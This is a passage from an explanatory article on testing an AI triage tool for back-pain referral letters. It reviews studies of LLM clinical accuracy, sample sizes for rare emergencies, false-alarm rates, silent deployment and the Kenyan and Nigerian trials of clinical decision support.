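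In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 heart admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, releasing the evidence in stages and having AI systems decide what to do at each stage. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failures were leaving out an urgent action and settling on an answer too early. The figure pools a leading commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with much smaller ones, and it concerns hospital heart patients, so it can't be used as an error rate for back-pain letters. But a tool could fail in a similar way there, for example by writing "possible cauda equina syndrome" and still proposing a routine scan instead of an urgent one.

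The FDA's version of the exam partly addresses the critics' objection, because it would test safety behaviour and require clinical confirmation afterwards. That objection is strongest when a maker offers only an exam score.

### Choosing letters, right answers and pass marks

The service should test the tool on its intended use, in this case typed letters from local GPs about adults with back pain. Because emergencies are rare, the service needs two sets of letters. The first should include every letter from a past period, perhaps 1,000 in a row. McKinney and colleagues favour consecutive cases because they help to capture the unclear presentations that textbook examples leave out. Testing on this set shows how often the tool would flag back pain as an emergency when it is not.

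The other set contains letters about patients who turned out to have a dangerous condition. Staff can find these letters by searching hospital records for confirmed diagnoses and working back to the GP's referral. They should use only letters that GPs sent to physiotherapy. When a GP recognises an emergency and sends the patient straight to hospital, the letter probably names the suspected condition, so flagging that letter is very little evidence that the tool works.

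Each file should contain only the information the triage desk had at the time. If someone leaves a later scan report in it, the tool can copy the diagnosis from the report. The service should also withhold the letters from the tool's maker until the test is over, since a maker that had seen them could adjust the tool to fit them.

At least two clinicians with no stake in the purchase then label every letter independently, without seeing the tool's output, and a third settles disagreements. They should record both the urgency a careful reader would give the letter and the patient's eventual diagnosis. If a patient's bladder symptoms began a week after the GP wrote, no reader could have known, so it would be unfair to count that letter as the tool's mistake. The service should still keep it in the results, to show how many emergencies triage by letter cannot catch, whether a clinician or the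 tool reads the letters.

Experts can disagree widely when they grade long answers instead of choosing a label. In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) gave five published cases of low back pain to three reasoning models (mid-2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem in steps before answering. Five Austrian physiotherapy lecturers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans, and every median score was 8 or 9 out of 10. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, they reached 0.12 overall and 0.00 for quality of reasoning, the study's main outcome. This may be partly because most scores were high, which left little difference between answers to agree about. Even so, the high scores are weak evidence that the answers were good. One of the five patients had a tumour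 pressing on the cauda equina, with numbness in the saddle area and incontinence, but a single textbook case cannot show how often the models would miss this condition.

Before anyone runs the tool, the service should write down which results would make it refuse the product. People who have already seen a score of 88% can easily persuade themselves that 88% is good enough. The service might require that the tool:

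- misses no more dangerous letters than its own physiotherapists do when they read the same letters;
- has a miss rate that is very unlikely to exceed 1%;
- marks no more than one harmless letter in 20 as an emergency.

It should also fix the model version and settings for the whole test, so that the results describe one product.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

The published test closest to the running case is *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Beijing. In December 2025, the researchers gave both models the records of 160 outpatients with low back pain, 20 for each of eight conditions. The models worked from a one-sentence complaint in one round and from a 33-item questionnaire on symptoms, history and examination in another. "Triage" here meant deciding whether the cause was musculoskeletal and, if not,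 naming the right department; the study did not measure urgency. With the questionnaire, ChatGPT sorted 93.1% of patients correctly and DeepSeek 90.6%.

Results for some dangerous conditions were much worse than those averages. The table gives the questionnaire results for the four conditions the researchers treated as red-flag diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of the 20 patients the model sorted correctly, and the last column counts errors reviewers thought could delay care. DeepSeek's sensitivity for infection is derived from the study's totals.

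| Condition | Sensitivity, ChatGPT 5.1 | Sensitivity, DeepSeek V3.2 | Right diagnosis, ChatGPT / DeepSeek | Errors that could delay care, ChatGPT / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture from osteoporosis | 100% | 100% | 100% / 85% | 0 / 2 |
| Spinal infection | 100% | 90% | 85% / 65% | 2 / 8 |
| Cancer spread to the spine | 85% | 80% | 75% / 55% | 6 / 9 |
| Multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) | 60% | 55% | Not scored | 8 / 9 |

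Myeloma can feel like ordinary back pain, and doctors usually need blood tests, scans or a biopsy to find it. A physiotherapist with the same questionnaire might have missed many of these patients too. The study cannot show whether that is true, because the surgeons who set the correct diagnoses had fuller records than the models did. Some sorting errors are also not dangerous. Ma and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes mistook metastatic cancer for myeloma, which would send the patient to the wrong cancer specialist rather than home. The number of errors that could delay care is therefore more useful here than sensitivity. There were such errors for 16 of 80 patients with ChatGPT and 28 of 80 with DeepSeek, which is not reassuring. The eight conditions in the study did not include cauda equina syndrome.

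ChatGPT sorted all 20 infection patients correctly, but a tool with a fairly high miss rate could do that by luck. Suppose a tool's true miss rate is p. It catches any one case with probability 1 − p, and it catches n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which a perfect run has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

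Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A tool that misses none of 20 dangerous cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 15%. To lower that limit to 1%, the service needs about 300 dangerous cases with no misses, or about 475 if the tool misses one.

The 300 cases must come from 300 different patients. Running 30 letters ten times each still gives 30 cases. The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If ten of the 300 patients had cauda equina syndrome and the tool caught them all, its miss rate for that condition could still be about one in four.

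Few services could collect so many cases alone. Rhon, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses*, followed 1.2 million adults who sought care for low back pain in the US military health system. Within 90 days, about 0.7% had a diagnosis of cancer, spinal fracture, cauda equina syndrome or spinal infection. This total adds the separate figures, so it may count some patients more than once. At that rate, a service with 300 letters a month would see about two such patients a month and need nearly 12 years to collect 300 such cases.

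The large test therefore has to come from the tool's maker or from many services pooling their records. A single service can still run a smaller test to check that its own letters don't cause unusual errors. Sixty local cases without a miss would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 5%. That result would be too weak to approve a tool for triage, although several misses among the 60 would be enough to reject it.

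### Repeating runs and changing the wording

The service should run each letter through the tool several times, because the tool can give different answers for the same letter. If the tool labels an emergency letter correctly on 80% of runs, a single run would probably show no error. Five runs would show at least one error about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Models often change their answers when a hard question is repeated. In a 2025 study by Landon, Savage and colleagues, summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, six models were each asked four difficult questions about hospital care five times. The models often reversed their recommendations on identical prompts. Answers to exam questions change less often. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the number of questions on which a model's answer changed ranged from none to 12 out of 200.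 Turning down the setting that controls randomness helps but may not remove the problem. Knauer and colleagues set it to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and got outputs that were often, but not always, identical.

Knauer and colleagues tested consistency by running each task five times and using software to score how similar the texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The median scores were 0.90 to 0.94, which the paper considers sufficiently reliable. But two long answers that differ only in the words "routine" and "emergency" could also score very high, so for a referral tool it is better to count the letters whose urgency label changed between runs.

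A maker could also run each letter through the tool three times and keep the most urgent label. This would reduce missed emergencies but increase false alarms, so the service would have to test the tool when used this way.

The wording of an instruction can affect a model's answers as much as chance does. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, tested GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 on 80 invented cases. In 24 of them, the patient needed urgent care for a problem such as an infected joint, a dislocation or a damaged blood vessel. The researchers gave the model each case with three instructions: to answer a patient, support a general physician, or support an orthopaedic surgeon. Two surgeons scored the answers without being told which instruction had produced them.

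| Instruction | Urgent cases under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Answer a patient | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| Support a general physician | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |
| Support an orthopaedic surgeon | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

The medical facts were the same each time, but the model ran only once per case and instruction, so some of the difference may be luck. The gap between the patient and physician versions could easily be chance, and the gap between the patient and surgeon versions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). All three instructions also barred the model from asking questions, which may have made it look worse than it would in a real conversation. Still, the patient version had the most misses, which is a concern for lay people who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor. A clinic that buys a finished product usually cannot see the maker's instructions, so it should ask whether the maker used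 the same ones in its tests.

Gökmen and colleagues also wrote 20 pairs of cases that differed in one fact, such as a fever, a past cancer or new weakness. In six pairs, the model's advice did not change as it should have, mostly because it did not become more urgent when the researchers added a warning sign.

A service can copy this method with few resources. It could take 50 ordinary back-pain letters and add a sentence about numbness to each, using the different phrases GPs and patients use, such as "saddle anaesthesia", "numb down below" and "can't feel when wiping". The tool should classify every altered letter as an emergency. This gives it far more test cases of cauda equina syndrome than the service will ever see. A failure would be more informative than a perfect result. The invented letters should not count towards the 300, because they resemble one another and reflect the tester's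 own idea of how an emergency is described.

### Scoring harm and checking patient groups

Two tools with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm if one labels ten routine letters "urgent" and the other labels ten emergencies "routine". The simplest way to show the difference is a three-by-three table that compares the correct label (routine, urgent or emergency) with the tool's label. The number of emergencies labelled "routine" should have its own pass mark, which the tool must meet whatever its average score.

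Free-text answers need more careful scoring. Gökmen and colleagues counted an answer as under-triage if it offered reassurance that might delay care, even when the word "urgent" appeared elsewhere. By the same principle, a referral tool should fail if it prints "emergency" above a summary reading "likely simple sciatica", because a busy reviewer may remember the summary rather than the warning.

Clinicians should do this scoring themselves, at least on a good sample. Using another language model as the judge is much cheaper, and Chen and colleagues did so for most of their decisions, with clinicians checking some of them. The model and the clinicians differed most on potential harm.

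The service should then report the results by patient group. McKinney and colleagues recommend planning comparisons by age, sex, race and ethnicity in advance, because an overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. The two studies most relevant to red flags, from Beijing and Turkey, report results by disease or instruction, but not by age, sex or ethnicity.

Small numbers are a problem here too. If 30 of the 300 dangerous letters concern patients who needed an interpreter, the model could get all 30 right and its true miss rate for such patients could still be about 10%. The service can learn more by changing one detail in a letter and running it again. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which medically irrelevant details about a patient's background changed a model's recommendations. A tester could swap the patient's name for one common in another ethnic group, or add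 that the patient lives in a hostel, and count how often the urgency changes. Because each letter is compared with an altered copy of itself, a few hundred letters can reveal a bias that group averages would not show.

Age and sex are harder to test this way in back pain. A 78-year-old woman is more likely than a 30-year-old man to have a fracture from osteoporosis, so a change in urgency may be appropriate. Clinicians would have to decide beforehand which changes they expect.

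### False alarms when danger is rare

A tool can detect most emergencies even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 referred patients have a dangerous condition, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The tool finds 90 of the 100 patients in danger and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, or 990 people. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or one in 12, are correct.

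The 1% is an assumption. Rhon and colleagues found a rate of 1.5% when they counted kidney stones, aortic aneurysm and ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine) as well as the more familiar serious conditions, but left out urinary infections and gynaecological conditions. The rate for cancer, fracture, cauda equina syndrome and spinal infection alone was the 0.7% used above.

| Share of patients in danger | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
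|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 1.5% (broad list) | 135 | 15 | 985 | 12.1% |
| 0.7% (narrow list) | 63 | 7 | 993 | 6.0% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because almost everyone is in the harmless group whichever rate is right. Only better specificity reduces it. At 99% specificity, the false alarms in the 0.7% row would fall from 993 to 99.

Whether 993 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each alarm. A service that handles 300 letters a month would take nearly three years to reach 10,000, so the tool would raise about 30 false alarms a month alongside two real ones. Many services would accept this if each alarm led to a ten-minute telephone call, which takes about five hours a month in total, but the tool would be unusable if each alarm led to a same-day MRI scan.

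Neither of the cited rates will fit a physiotherapy service exactly. The military patients had an average age of 35 and none was over 65, so an older population would probably have more fractures and cancers. The recorded cancers included bladder, bowel and ovarian cancers, some of which may have been unrelated to the back pain. GPs also send some of the most obvious emergencies elsewhere instead of referring them to physiotherapy. A service should count its own cases over a year or two and redo the calculation with those figures.

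Cauda equina syndrome alone is even rarer. Rhon and colleagues found 187 cases among the 1.2 million patients, or about 1.5 in 10,000, and they cite earlier work that puts the rate in primary care at eight in 10,000. Even at the higher rate, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would find about seven of the eight cases among 10,000 patients and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms.

A useless program can have higher overall accuracy than a useful one. If 1% of patients are in danger, a program that labels every letter "routine" is 99% accurate, while the tool in the example is 90% accurate.

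### Why agreement with a guideline is a weaker test

Much of the musculoskeletal research compares chatbots' advice with clinical guidelines. After the 2023 viewpoint called for testing, its lead author helped run one such study. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (2025), Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues asked 2024 versions of the six chatbots nine questions about nerve pain from the lower back, three times each. Reviewers graded whether and how strongly the answers recommended each test or treatment, and compared the grades with points on which guidelines agree. Perplexity matched on 67%, Gemini on 63%, Copilot on 44%, and ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Claude on 33% each.

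The individual answers are more informative than the totals, because a match rate can give errors with different risks the same weight. All six chatbots correctly advised against routine scans. All six also lost a mark for recommending exercise more strongly than the guidelines do, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. Four of the six lost just as much for saying that a patient "could" see a surgeon, instead of the guidelines' "should", in circumstances that included a new foot drop, which can mean that a nerve is failing.

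The wording of the chatbots' repeated answers varied a great deal, with a median overlap between 26% and 68%. The reviewers' grades for those answers varied much less, so the advice changed less than the wording.

A second study reports a better result but used a less rigorous method. In *A cross-sectional study on ChatGPT’s alignment with clinical practice guidelines*, two physiotherapists wrote 20 questions about musculoskeletal rehabilitation and scored GPT-4's answers against guidelines. Accuracy averaged 4.62 out of 5, while consistency across repeated questions scored lowest, at 3.85. The study also reports agreement of 0.90 for questions about diseases and 0.56 for questions about rehabilitation, but these figures measure agreement between the two raters, not agreement with the guidelines.

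Guideline questions are about typical patients, and their answers are in published documents that may have been in the model's training data. Triage depends on noticing details in an individual letter. A model can correctly answer that saddle numbness needs an emergency scan and still miss "numb since Saturday" in the fourth line of a letter mostly about other things. Clinics still need a tool whose answers agree with guidelines, because one that recommends the wrong treatment for ordinary sciatica will mislead far more people than have cauda equina syndrome. But a high rate of agreement with guidelines gives no estimate of how many emergencies the tool would miss.

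A model can also fail to apply general knowledge to a particular patient when it plans treatment. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, Cali, Yorukoglu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-4.1 once for a six-week programme for each of five sports injuries. Two experienced sports physiotherapists gave the programme for a healed collarbone fracture 5.00 out of 5, but the one for a basketball player eight weeks after knee ligament surgery averaged 1.88. The prompt partly explains the low score, because recovery from that operation takes six to 12 months or longer, not six weeks. A physiotherapist would have objected to the request, and a clinic should check whether its tool flags such problems.

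### What carries over from older models

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek have replaced all the models in these musculoskeletal studies, including the two most recent, ChatGPT 5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant. Chen and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by November 2026. GPT-4 and the 2024 chatbots belong to an even earlier generation, and their match rates should not be used to judge a product on sale now. Newer models would probably score higher on most of these tests, but nobody should assume how much better they would do on rare, dangerous cases.

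The findings that do not depend on one model's ability are more likely to hold for future models. A perfect score on 20 patients will still be weak evidence, and false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever dangerous cases are rare and specificity is imperfect. Models may become less sensitive to wording as they improve, but checking for this takes little effort.

A newer model will also still be limited by the information it receives. Ma and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.1 diagnosed 10% of the osteoporotic fractures from a one-sentence complaint and 100% from the questionnaire. More information did not always help. DeepSeek correctly classified all 20 patients whose cancer had spread from the single sentence, but only 16 from the questionnaire. Still, a service that receives three-line letters may gain more from a better referral form than from a newer model, and it can test this on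 the same set of old cases. It should run the final test on the exact model version it intends to use, and keep the letters so that it can repeat the test when the maker changes the model.

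## Testing a tool in real clinics

The referral tool could pass every test on old letters and still fail in a clinic. Suppose a letter about a patient with new numbness in the saddle area arrives at 4.55 on a Friday afternoon. The tool correctly proposes "emergency", but the triage desk closed at 4.30, so nobody sees the proposal until Monday. A test on old letters would count this as a success. It would also miss a physiotherapist who stops opening letters because the tool is usually right, or a badly scanned letter that reaches the tool as half a page.

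According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the FDA warned in an earlier request for comments that fixed benchmarks and tests on past data poorly predict how a device will behave in live use. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that such tests may miss problems with how people use the tool, how it fits into their work and which patients it is used for. WSGR, a law firm, adds that for some uses the FDA may want makers to test the clinician and the tool together. Testing them together suits the back-pain service, because a patient's appointment depends on the physiotherapist's final decision.

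### Five methods of clinical confirmation

Crowell & Moring compares clinical confirmation, the second stage of the FDA's proposed testing, to a doctor's supervised practice. The agency's discussion paper describes five methods, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The finished product processes real past records | Accuracy on cases with known outcomes | What staff would do with the output |
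| Silent deployment | The product processes live cases and hides its output | Technical failures, number of alarms, disagreements with staff | What staff would do with the output |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present scripted cases | Whether a tool that talks to patients asks the right questions | How real patients describe their symptoms |
| Clinician adjudication | Qualified clinicians judge the output on real cases | Quality where there is no single right answer | Anything missing from the record they read |
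| Prospective study | Clinicians use the tool in care, ideally alongside a randomly chosen group without it | Effects on decisions, time and patients | Rare harms, unless the study is enormous |

The service's test on old letters counts as retrospective evaluation if it used the finished product. A score for the foundation model alone isn't enough because, as WSGR points out, the maker's instructions, search step and screen design also affect the result. The old letters should therefore go through the same scanner and inbox connection as new ones.

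Actors would add little to testing a tool that only reads letters, but they would be useful if the maker added a chatbot that questioned patients before triage. An actor could mention numbness only when asked. Ten actors could also present more cases of cauda equina syndrome in a day than the service is likely to receive in three years.

Adjudication is a way of scoring, and a service can combine it with any of the other methods. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could supply the adjudicators, according to Arnold & Porter. Independent adjudicators would help a small service whose clinicians all have a stake in the purchase.

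### Silent deployment on live letters

In the review *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, Cha (2026) recommends a silent run after benchmark tests and before any supervised use. During this run, the software should record the tool's proposal, the physiotherapist's own decision and the time of each.

In three months, the back-pain service would receive about 900 letters. If the tool marked 5% of the harmless ones as emergencies, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.6% to 6.4%, which is precise enough to plan staffing. But only about six of the 900 patients would have a dangerous condition, so even if the tool caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. A silent run can show whether a tool raises too many false alarms, but it cannot replace the large pooled test on dangerous cases.

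The physiotherapist can also be wrong. If the physiotherapist and the tool both classify a letter as routine, nobody has a reason to look again, and a shared mistake stays hidden. After 90 days, the service should search hospital records for all 900 patients, including those on whom the two agreed.

Hiding the output also creates an ethical problem, because the tool might correctly flag an emergency that the physiotherapist has marked as routine. Leaving that warning unread for three months would be indefensible. A second clinician, outside the triage desk, should check every such disagreement the same day and telephone the patient if the letter supports the flag. At a 5% false alarm rate, this means about 15 unnecessary checks a month.

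### Choosing among the methods

The FDA's paper suggests that some devices would not need a prospective study, but doesn't say which. A service can decide by asking what could still go wrong after a simpler test. Very little could go wrong with a leaflet that a physiotherapist edits, so the physiotherapist's careful reading is enough. For a drafted note, adjudicators should compare the text with a recording of the consultation, because they can't tell from the note alone what it omits.

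Referral triage with clinician review needs a silent run and then a study in which physiotherapists see the tool's proposals, because the result depends on how they respond. Prospective evidence is even more necessary for a tool that acts without a clinician, like the app that some National Health Service (NHS) patients use for back pain, because no one checks for errors before they reach the patient.

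WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether makers should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a clinician's unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or no care at all. If letters currently go unread for nine days, a tool that makes slightly more errors than a physiotherapist could still get some patients seen sooner. But the service should first check whether an extra hour of staff time each day would clear the backlog without the tool.

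### Penda Health's 2025 study

Some of the most detailed evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic record. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis, it sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

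*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked the visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

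Penda had to revise the tool and its rollout to get these results. An earlier version, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, was used in about 60% of visits, and staff often ignored correct advice. The automatic version at first raised too many red alerts about missing history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The benefit grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

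Patients reported a smaller difference than the physicians did. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and chance could easily explain the gap. One possible reason is that the physicians were judging records, which can look better when a tool prompts someone to write down more, even if the patient gets the same care. Apart from one at Nairobi County, the researchers all worked for Penda or OpenAI, so an outside test was desirable.

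Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company. Innolitics reports that under the FDA's proposals, an AI adjudicator would have to be as independent of the tool's maker as a human one, and this result is a good argument for that requirement.

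Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. Using the tool changed what they did in a visit before any advice appeared. They may have learned to avoid mistakes, or learned what to type to avoid a warning.

### The randomised trial in the same clinics

A stronger test followed within months. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. This was a cluster-randomised trial, meaning that each officer's patients were all placed in the same arm as a group.

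The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which arm each patient was in, and pairs of family physicians judged each reported event.

| Result | With the tool | Without the tool |
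|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

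Physicians who reviewed notes from 2,000 consultations gave the tool group's notes better ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with an adjusted odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. The tool did not measurably change the management of high blood pressure or child malnutrition, or the use of antibiotics for fever. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient that the model cost.

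The claim in the paper's summary that the tool is safe is stronger than the data support. According to the more cautious discussion section, the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and had no planned test of whether care with the tool was at least as safe as care without it. The interval for death or hospital admission ranged from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Based on a separate calculation, a trial would likely need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in these events.

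GPT-4o is now several generations old, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. The clinics were private, urban and already well audited, so they may have had less room to improve than others.

### Why the rates and the odds ratio point in opposite directions

Treatment failures were more common with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08. But the adjusted odds ratio, which comes from a model that accounts for differences between clinics and between individual officers, favours the tool.

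The two arms were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool arm and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the arm with more patients at those clinics will have more failures even if the tool has no effect. An invented example with two clinics shows how large this difference can be.

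| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| B, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, though differences between individual officers may also have contributed. Randomising 103 officers is less likely to produce similar groups than randomising 9,000 patients.

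The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinic, but it still doesn't show a benefit. The tool arm lost 61 patients to follow-up, while the other arm lost 29. Each arm had only about 100 failures, so a few dozen missing patients could change the result. Fourteen of the 16 clinics had estimates favouring the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

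### The review of 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also asked their expert panel to review 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. The panel judged the advice, whether the clinical officer followed it, and whether that response was justified.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
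| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The panel therefore considered about 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and 72% of the officers' responses unjustified. The totals also show that the officers' main mistake was ignoring good advice. Even if every officer who fully followed the advice was wrong to do so, and every response to neutral or unsafe advice was unjustified, officers would still have wrongly set aside some or all of an acceptable warning in at least 439 cases.

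This may partly explain why patients did not clearly benefit, and a more accurate model alone would not fix it. Clinicians may ignore a warning because, for example, they are in a hurry, a drug is out of stock or they have already explained a different plan to the patient. Experiments on clinicians' reliance on AI have also examined the opposite error, accepting bad advice.

The review covered only cases where the tool raised an alert, so it cannot show how often the tool gave a green signal to a patient in danger, which is the more important number for a back-pain service.

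### A Nigerian study that checked the notes against the patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) measured the limits of judging care from written notes. Community health workers examined 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from a language model, and could then revise it. A physician at the clinic separately examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, so no patient's care depended on the model.

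The physician then rated both of the worker's plans without being told which one the worker had written with the feedback. An early software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first, so the ratings cover only later patients, about 450 of them. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

After getting the tool's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and they said it had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Slightly fewer plans had missing drugs or instructions, but the feedback also added tests that the physicians considered useless. According to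 the laboratory results, it led workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and they did not find significantly more patients with any of the three.

Academic physicians then reviewed the notes of 59 patients whom they had never met. They judged that the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients saw a drop of 3.6 points, which could again have been due to chance.

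Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, which came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics, who were more highly trained, may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. The study does not show which group was right. The laboratory tests, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of a note, showed no clear benefit, but they covered only three conditions.

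The Kenyan and Nigerian results are fairly consistent. In both countries, people reading the records saw better care, but patients' outcomes, laboratory results and the assessments of physicians in the room showed little or no change. For the back-pain service, having a panel reread referral letters is therefore a useful test of how well the tool reads them, but a weak test of whether patients get the right appointment. Checking the appointments requires contacting the patients.

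### How few musculoskeletal studies measure patients' outcomes

Musculoskeletal care has far less evidence of this kind. Cha searched for rehabilitation studies published up to July 2026 and found 43 publications on 42 studies, of which 15 mainly concerned muscles, joints, the spine or sport. Most tested a model's answers to questions or written cases. Two of the publications were randomised trials, but only one of the 42 studies directly measured an outcome in patients. Cha notes that researchers may be less likely to publish failures, so even the encouraging results on written cases may be too favourable.

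Sports medicine is in a similar position. Dergaa, Dergaa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, found 32 sources. Thirteen compared a model's output with experts or guidelines, and 12 were reviews or perspectives. The remaining seven were observational, and the review's breakdown of them lists no randomised trials. The review did not assess the quality of its sources, and its authors disclose that they co-wrote 16 of the 52 works they cite. Despite these weaknesses, its first research priority, prospective testing in clinics, agrees with Cha's.

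In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers recorded a musculoskeletal diagnosis for 1,392 people, or 15% of those analysed. The planned subgroups were based on age, time of visit and a few tracked conditions such as high blood pressure, so the result for musculoskeletal patients is unknown. A separate analysis of them would have included only about 30 failures, given the overall failure rate of 2%.

A service offered a musculoskeletal product should therefore ask the maker for a prospective study, though the maker may send a benchmark score instead.

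### Reporting standards

Nobody can repeat such a study, or tell whether its results apply to the product now on sale, unless the researchers report the exact model or version, the full instructions and the settings. Of the 43 publications in Cha's review, 33 gave the exact model or version, 12 gave the full instructions and five gave the settings.

Several checklists cover the different stages of testing:

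- TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare.
- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which would include the test on old letters.
- DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use in live care, including how people interact with the tool.
- SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol of a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results.
- The CONSORT extension for cluster trials covers studies that randomise clinicians or clinics instead of patients.

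Agweyu and colleagues followed the last of these and CONSORT-AI. Researchers using CONSORT-AI report, among other things, which version of the tool they used, how they handled poor-quality inputs, what people did with the output and what errors occurred. These are also good questions for a buyer to ask. A badly designed study can still meet every item, because a completed checklist shows only that the information is there.

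### A trial for the back-pain service

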